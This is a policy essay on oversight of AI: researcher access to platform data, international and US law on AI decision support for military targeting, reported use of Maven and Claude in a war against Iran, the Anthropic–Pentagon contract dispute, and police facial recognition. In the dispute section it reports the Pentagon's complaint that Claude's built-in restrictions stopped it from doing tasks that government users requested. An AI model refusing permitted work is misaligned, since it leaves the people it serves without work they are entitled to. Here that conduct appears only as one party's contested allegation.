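American law gives researchers no right to platform data comparable to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would help, but Congress has not passed it. Requests under Article 40 must concern risks in the EU, so it is not a substitute for an American law.

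Researchers in the United States therefore depend on volunteers or on the platforms' voluntary cooperation, which the platforms can withdraw. Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less transparent and that Facebook had last updated the dataset they used in 2022. Platforms can also obstruct research that relies on volunteers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed, saying it was protecting users' privacy.

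### The platforms' objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving researchers data. What someone reads or watches can reveal their health, politics or sexuality, and a user who donates her feed also hands over posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected users' data through a personality quiz. These risks are good reasons to vet researchers and restrict what they can take away, as Article 40 does, but weaker reasons to refuse aggregate data, such as how often a feed shows the same theme to users of a certain age.

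Platforms also want to protect trade secrets, since a competitor could learn from the weights in a ranking formula. Article 40 lets them object on these grounds, but they must suggest another way to provide the information. Many studies don't need the weights. Milli and colleagues, for example, measured what Twitter's ranking promoted by looking only at the tweets it selected.

The third objection is that spammers could use details of the ranking to push their own posts to the top. This is a good argument against publishing every signal and weight, but a weaker one against giving vetted researchers confidential access, since they can publish their findings without revealing the formula.

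But confidentiality makes those findings harder for others to check. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate the effect of Facebook's emergency changes only because Meta had given them access to a separate dataset.

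## What rules apply when AI advises on military targets?

Researchers cannot test software that recommends military targets the way they can test a social media feed, with a few automated accounts, because armed forces keep the software and its data secret. Civilians therefore depend mainly on the rules that bind the armed forces.

The law of armed conflict covers every attack, whatever technology the attacker uses. Most of the newer, more specific rules deal with autonomous weapons and leave out software that only gives advice.

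### Weapons that choose targets and software that recommends them

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) compares autonomous weapons with AI systems that support targeting decisions but leave the decision to attack to a person.

Targeting can be divided into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and planning how to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon operates only during the attack. AI decision support can help in every phase, although its use in setting overall goals is probably still more an aspiration than a reality. It may describe a situation, such as a vehicle being behind a building, predict what will happen next, or recommend a target or munition.

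| | Autonomous weapon system | Targeting decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Carries out a targeting decision | Informs a person's decision |
| When people judge whether the attack is legal | Before they activate the weapon | After they see the output |
| How an error causes harm | The weapon attacks the wrong target | A person believes the error and acts on it |
| Main concern | Users cannot foresee or control the effects | Users rely too heavily on the output |
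| Legal review before use | Clearly required | Disputed |

Decision support looks safer than an autonomous weapon because a person can catch a mistake before it kills anyone. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can reduce the operator to passively approving whatever the system recommends. When that happens, the software is effectively an autonomous weapon.

### The same software in both categories

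Suppose an army fits a drone with software that recognises tanks. In one setting, the software marks each tank on a screen and an operator approves or rejects each strike. In another, the drone attacks anything in a given area that the software classifies as a tank, without the operator's approval. The software is decision support in the first setting and part of an autonomous weapon in the second, even though it makes the same recognition errors in both.

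The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on how an army configures and commands it, as well as on the technology. Some experimental programmes connect decision support directly to fire control, so that the AI points the weapon and a person only has to agree.

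An army can therefore easily avoid a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons by adding an approval button, without improving the software or giving the operator more time. A bank can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR in a similar way, by having a clerk confirm each refusal.

### The law of targeting

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to both kinds of system. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) describes a consensus among states that it applies whether a person or an AI system carries out the task. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but three of its basic principles also bind them as customary law:

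- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
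- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Software recommendations can help an officer apply these principles, but a high accuracy figure may mislead her. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The software detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It will flag 90 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. An officer who attacked every flagged vehicle without further checks would probably not have done everything feasible to verify her targets.

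The protocol requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, and they cannot pass this duty to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools to some extent, but states still dispute how much. No treaty sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for checking a recommendation. After a mistaken attack, investigators may struggle to work out why the software recommended the target, or which of the many people who built, trained and used it made the mistake. An officer who honestly believed a false recommendation would also be hard to convict of deliberately attacking civilians.

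### Must armies review software that only recommends?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before they use it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less clear whether a program that produces a list of targets does.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, has argued that many AI programs that advise on military targets require the same kind of review as weapons. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC treats decision support built into a weapon as a "means" of warfare, and decision support that influences how armies use weapons as part of a "method". The opposing argument is that a program that only informs people resembles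 a map or an intelligence report, which armies do not review as weapons. Blanchard and Bruun write that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

The ICRC's reading fits the purpose of the article better. If officers usually attack what the software recommends, its error rate matters to civilians at least as much as the missile's accuracy. But this reading needs a limit, since weather forecasts also influence how armies use weapons. It would be sensible to cover only software that identifies or ranks targets, or that estimates civilian harm.

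Even if every state accepted the ICRC's reading, the review would be a fairly weak check. Each state reviews its own weapons, no international body examines the results, and Article 36 doesn't require states to publish them. Armies also retrain and update software far more often than they redesign missiles, and the article doesn't specify which updates need a new review.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

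The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found them and pointed them out to the operator.

Both types must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every strike. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

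Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming missiles do not. The army's tank-hunting drone would need this approval only if it could attack without an operator selecting the target. If the same recognition software ran on a computer at headquarters and sent coordinates to artillery crews, it would probably not count as a weapon system, so the directive would not apply.

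Other American policies cover software of this kind, but mostly in general terms. The Defense Department's ethical principles of 2020 call for all its AI to be traceable and reliable, among other things. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a more specific framework, which prohibited using AI to estimate a planned strike's civilian casualties without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. These are executive policies, so a later administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

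The annual defence authorisation acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 set no conditions that targeting software must meet before an officer relies on it. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, which could extend to targeting software.

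The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for 2027, completed in June 2026, would go further by writing the directive's review process into law and requiring systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The record-keeping rule could be especially useful for decision support, because investigators could check what the software had recommended and why. But several other requirements, such as a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control, make sense mainly for weapons.

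The draft's rules on nuclear weapons would restrict AI's decisions but not its advice. They would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets. In a separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use.

The committee draft is not binding, and it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon is also organising for wider use of autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that leaders issued the memo two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the new command.

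### Policies in other countries

British policy covers decision support more clearly. Since November 2024 a Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, has applied to AI throughout the armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and senior officers are responsible for compliance. But the ministry checks its own compliance, and the directive gives injured civilians no right to a remedy.

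In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, traceability and the reduction of bias. They also apply to decision support, but are too general to specify how carefully an officer must check a recommendation.

In 2022 China proposed a much narrower restriction, a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. By its definition, such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. Few actual weapons would meet this definition, and software that recommends targets to an officer would not.

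### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states commit to testing their systems, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and training staff to resist automation bias. These are sensible measures for targeting software, but the declaration is not legally binding and has no body to monitor compliance. Russia and China have not endorsed it.

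A series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has also produced voluntary texts. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. Support was weaker at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states signed its recommendations, which ask governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. The United States and China did not sign.

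### The UN exchanges of June 2026

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/58, which set up three days of "informal exchanges" on military AI in Geneva. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, it dealt directly with decision support.

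Many participants argued that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for human judgement. India's ambassador said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

The participants agreed on none of these proposals. Klare reports that Russia firmly opposed binding measures and that the United States did not attend. The resolution asked only for a factual summary, according to UNODA (the UN's disarmament office), so the meeting could not have created any obligations. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, suggests that the exchanges could develop into a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult.

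### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons are much further along. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An expert group has worked on a draft since 2023. The Lieber Institute describes the 2025 version as having two tiers. The first would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, including those whose effects the operator cannot anticipate or control as the law requires. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

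In September 2026 the group adopted its final report. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons. The convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November, was then to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a compromise that moved the deadline to 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

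Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

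On 21 November, states adopted a mandate for the expert group to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting ends. Any member can block that decision. Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a treaty mandate, but EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts.

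The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it does not cover software that recommends targets to a person who really decides. It might still affect borderline cases. If the group defines how much control a person must have, an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds might not have enough, and states could then treat the system as autonomous.

Blanchard and Bruun discuss whether states should add decision support to these talks or create a separate forum for it. Adding it would draw on a decade of expertise on human control, but the talks might become too broad to produce anything. A new forum could also cover surveillance and data, but it would take time to set up, and its rules might contradict those on weapons. States could also address decision support only within general talks on military AI, which would probably produce principles with little detail. A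 separate forum seems the better choice after November, since states in the existing talks already have enough trouble agreeing on weapons.

### Would a binding treaty help?

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, has raised related doubts about a ban. He argues that weapons with some autonomy, such as homing munitions and ship defences, have existed for decades, so a broad ban could remove systems that protect people. Better weapon guidance may also reduce civilian deaths. Compliance with a ban would be hard to verify, because the same aircraft can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software.

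Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist, and wider counts exceed 120. The ICRC wants to ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. A ship's missile defence could remain legal under that proposal, which largely answers the worry that a treaty would ban useful systems.

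The argument that existing law is enough seems weak. Nearly every state agrees that the law applies, but they disagree about what it requires of an officer who receives targeting advice from AI. Voluntary guidelines could settle some of that disagreement. The American case for them would be more convincing if the United States had signed the voluntary recommendations in A Coruña or attended the exchanges in June.

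The difficulty of verifying compliance is a stronger objection. A treaty could still influence training, purchases and exports in the states that joined it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did so even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left that treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that states are most likely to abandon such commitments when they feel most endangered.

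A treaty's effect on decision-support software would depend largely on how it defined human control. If any human approval counted, armies could comply by having an operator approve the software's recommendations, even if she had no time to check them.

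## How is AI used in choosing targets, and what limits have been proposed?

Armed forces use AI to find and rank targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. The Israeli army has done so in Gaza, and the United States in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Both have confirmed that they use such software but have published little about how officers check its output, so many important details come from anonymous sources.

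### One target, from sensor data to strike

Suppose an army is looking for rockets hidden in a town. Drones film the streets, satellites photograph the roofs and an intelligence unit collects phone signals. An AI system combines these with older records, including a five-year-old entry that lists one building as a barracks. The first errors can arise at this stage, because the soldiers may have since left the building or a phone may have a new user. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to how a system will perform in another.

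The software then marks the building as a probable rocket store because trucks stop there at night, although trucks also stop at bakeries at night. The system may display its guess as a score of 87%, which looks like a measurement. It may also rank the building above other targets and suggest a weapon. If the data omit a family living upstairs, any estimate of civilian harm will be too low.

An officer reviews this nomination. To check it properly, she would need the images behind the score, the date of the old record and perhaps another drone flight. With thirty more nominations waiting, she may only confirm that a building stands at the coordinates. Time pressure is most harmful here because this review is usually the last good chance to stop a mistaken strike. Even a correct approval can become outdated if people take shelter in the building before the missile arrives.

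After a strike, analysts assess the damage, often from the air. They can see a collapsed roof but not who was under it. If they wrongly record a successful strike on a rocket store, the error stays in the data and may make the software look more accurate than it is.

The time pressure comes partly from the enemy, whose mobile launchers can drive away within minutes, and partly from the army's own choice of faster methods. In 2025 British forces tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia, and presented it as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

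### The Israeli tools in Gaza

Human Rights Watch has studied four digital tools that the Israeli army uses in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

| Tool | Reported purpose |
|---|---|
| Gospel | Lists buildings and other structures to attack |
| Lavender | Rates people by their suspected links to armed groups |
| Where's Daddy? | Tracks phones to signal when a targeted person is at a certain place, often the family home |
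| Evacuation monitoring | Uses phone data to estimate how many people have left an area |

Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. For example, people in Gaza share phones, lose them and often cannot charge them, so phone data can make an area look empty while families are still there.

The army itself has confirmed the use of Gospel. In November 2023 its website described automatic tools that produced targets at a fast pace.

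The claims about Lavender are more serious and less certain. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male, and one described himself as a rubber stamp.

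The army denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it has approved for attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently.

If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Outsiders have not been able to verify these figures or the army's denial. In both accounts, software processed intelligence about individuals and analysts looked at the results. The accounts differ on how carefully the analysts looked, which the army's internal records might settle.

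### Maven and Claude in the war against Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gave it long-term status.

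Human Rights Watch reports that American forces used Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in Iran and help select munitions. Pentagon figures show that use of Maven surged during the campaign, and senior officials credit AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. Hudson counts 13,500 American strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them. Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day, or one every three to four minutes. That rate doesn't prove that officers rushed their approvals, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

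On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. In May the head of US Central Command acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

In September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out this school strike and another strike on a sports complex, and that both were war crimes (AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). According to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission blamed the school strike on a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more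 convincing case.

The role of AI in these deaths is disputed. Some critics blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties in the campaign. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Shalev attributes the Minab strike to an old map. If he is right, the error came from the data, and officers without AI could have made it too. Speed may still have contributed, since officers who approve targets quickly have less chance to notice that a map is out of date.

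The Pentagon's inquiry could clarify this. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July, lawmakers were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly told staff that it would come out after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

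### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can limit how an army uses its software by writing conditions into the contract or building restrictions into the product, and Anthropic did both. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

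In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. The following week Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

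Amodei argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. It also complained that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in one overseas operation.

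Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that Claude did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her order blocks the measures challenged in that case but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

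On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more AI regulation. It left the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. For now, the Pentagon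 can keep Claude out of its systems.

Even if Anthropic wins, its terms would do little to limit decision support. Like most rules on autonomous weapons, they do not clearly cover software that only recommends targets, and American forces reportedly used Claude in Iran for roughly that purpose. An army can also switch to a supplier with looser terms, and civilians in the war zone cannot enforce a contract they are not party to. The Pentagon has a point that a private company is a poor substitute for a legislature, but Congress has not set its own conditions for targeting software.

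### Does better information spare civilians?

Supporters of military AI argue that faster and better information can protect civilians. Software could compare an old map with last week's satellite images and warn an officer that a barracks has become a school. It could also find a time when a street is empty, or suggest a smaller bomb. The ICRC accepts that such tools might help armies reduce civilian harm.

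There is little public evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017.

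Better detection can put civilians at risk, because finding a vehicle does not establish that the people in it are combatants. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle American personnel had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

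An army could use the time these systems save to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use the systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If so, officers get more nominations to review but no more time for each.

### A moratorium on AI-based targeting

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want states to stop using any AI system, including generative AI, as the basis for targeting decisions. States would also have to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states guaranteed that:

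- people keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale they can mentally cope with;
- life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice;
- systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable;
- systems do not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights.

These conditions address most of the errors in the rocket example. But the moratorium could become permanent if the requirement for explainable systems is interpreted strictly, because even engineers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular output.

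A moratorium might also remove useful warnings, although the phrase "as the basis for targeting decisions" seems to allow software that only warns an officer that civilians are nearby. This exception would be sensible because an error by such software could not add a building to the target list. However, an officer could still take the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are nearby.

Compliance would be very hard to verify. Investigators cannot tell from a strike site whether software nominated the target. Even if they were allowed into a headquarters, the army could claim that the decision rested on an officer's judgement and that the AI only organised the intelligence. The Israeli army already describes Lavender in similar terms. A state that stopped using AI could not know whether its enemy had done the same, so a major power is unlikely to agree to stop during a war.

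### Proposals that stop short of a ban

In April 2025 four scholars, Marta Bo, Ingvild Bode, Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz, made a submission to the UN on military AI decision-support systems. According to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025), they asked states to reassert the role of human legal reasoning in military decisions, recognise how these systems subtly influence people, and strengthen international discussion of them. Bo objects to calling the systems "mere tools" because they can shape a decision that a person formally makes.

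The scholars' requests are compatible with the military argument, since an army could meet them and still keep software that gives it better information. But the scholars do not specify how long a review should take or what error rate is acceptable, so an inspector would have nothing definite to check.

The ICRC also accepts decision support in principle. It recommends that armies use AI to support human judgement without replacing it, and that they give users enough time and information to question the output. This approach would preserve any benefit to civilians better than a moratorium would, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an officer really exercised judgement.

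Blanchard and Bruun's options for international talks include a separate forum on decision support. They also want states to apply lessons from the debate on autonomous weapons and to commission research on what remains unknown. It would be useful to study whether armies that use these systems harm fewer civilians per strike, but armies would have to share data that they now keep secret.

### Testing, logs and slower approvals

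Technical measures are easier to define. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices for testing, audits and reviews after attacks. Armies may start using systems before anyone can test them independently. The British army had a prototype of ASGARD in the Estonian exercise about four months after signing the contract.

Tests before use can measure how often software mistakes a bakery for a rocket store in images whose contents are already known. But tests cannot cover every town or enemy trick, so armies also need logs of real use. Besides the data and logic that the Senate committee's draft would require, a good log would record what the officer saw, how long she took and what she decided. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could then tell whether anyone had checked the map.

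An army could also set a minimum review time or limit the number of targets each officer approves in a shift. The Iran campaign averaged 430 targets a day in its first month. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve a day's targets in under two and a half hours. Spending an hour on each would take 54 officers working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a large army, which suggests that rushing the approval of fixed targets is mostly a choice. But proper verification would also require drones and analysts, and moving targets would need an exception so that troops under fire could respond in time.

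Slower approval does not guarantee careful review, because an officer could leave a file open for an hour without reading it. Inspectors could test whether officers are reading the files by adding false nominations to the queue, as airport security services insert fake images of weapons to test their screeners.

Secrecy makes these measures harder to verify, but inspectors with security clearance, such as those working for a parliamentary committee, could examine the logs without publishing them. Rival states would not let each other inspect their logs. Still, an army has more reason to adopt these measures on its own than to join a moratorium, since checking its targets also keeps it from wasting missiles on the wrong ones.

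Hudson points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would be easier to monitor than a moratorium, because outsiders can often establish that a strike killed civilians even if they cannot learn how the army chose the target. Armies would object that a pause during a war could help the enemy. Pausing only the type of target nomination that failed would reduce that risk. The audit would still have to be independent, whereas after Minab the Pentagon investigated itself and decided when the public could read the result.

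## Who checks AI decisions by police, border agencies and benefit offices?

Public agencies face more legal limits on their decisions than private companies do. A police stop has to respect human rights law, a benefits office can reclaim only what a statute allows, and a judge can overturn either decision. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible benefit fraud. The government had kept the risk model secret, and the court held that the legislation did not protect people's privacy well enough.

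But a judge can help only if somebody brings a case. Agencies rarely tell people that software has flagged them for a search or a fraud investigation, and they can often withhold details that might help offenders or endanger national security. Campaign groups and a trade union federation led the case against SyRI, rather than a person who had learned that the system had flagged them.

### Police and borders under the AI Act

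The AI Act lists many police and border uses of AI as high-risk. Providers register most high-risk systems in a public database, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that holds less information and is open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. A lawyer whose client was refused asylum therefore cannot look up whether the ministry uses software to assess applications.

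When a system identifies someone at a distance, the Act also requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border agencies where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Police can use the exceptions to the Act's ban on live facial recognition in public places only if their country has passed a law allowing such use. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and get each use authorised by a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the application fails, they must stop and delete the data.

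These strict conditions apply only to live use. If police record a crowd and search the footage the next day, the system is classed only as high-risk, and the duties for it do not start until December 2027. Even then, police will not need authorisation to first identify a suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* describes the Act's safeguards as vague at best and easy to circumvent at worst, and advises the UK not to copy them. The different treatment of live and recorded footage supports that criticism.

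### Facial recognition in the United Kingdom

Police in England and Wales use live facial recognition without a statute written for it. They rely on their general powers, on data protection and human rights law, and on their own policies. A camera scans the faces of passers-by, software compares them with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone who matches.

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. An officer could overrule the software, but Thompson still had to show he was not the wanted man.

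Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) concerns a version of the policy that the force adopted seven months after the stop. This version allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The judges held that these limits, together with senior authorisation and rules on watchlists, prevent arbitrary use.

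The judges did not decide whether the technology works well or treats ethnic groups equally. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's statutory equality duty, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) counts the case as only the second major court challenge to live facial recognition in England and Wales.

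On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises that police use will have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and that independent testers will check the software for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules.

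The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months. It also says crime there fell 10.5% from the previous year, but gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so the fall is weak evidence that the cameras prevented crime. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions.

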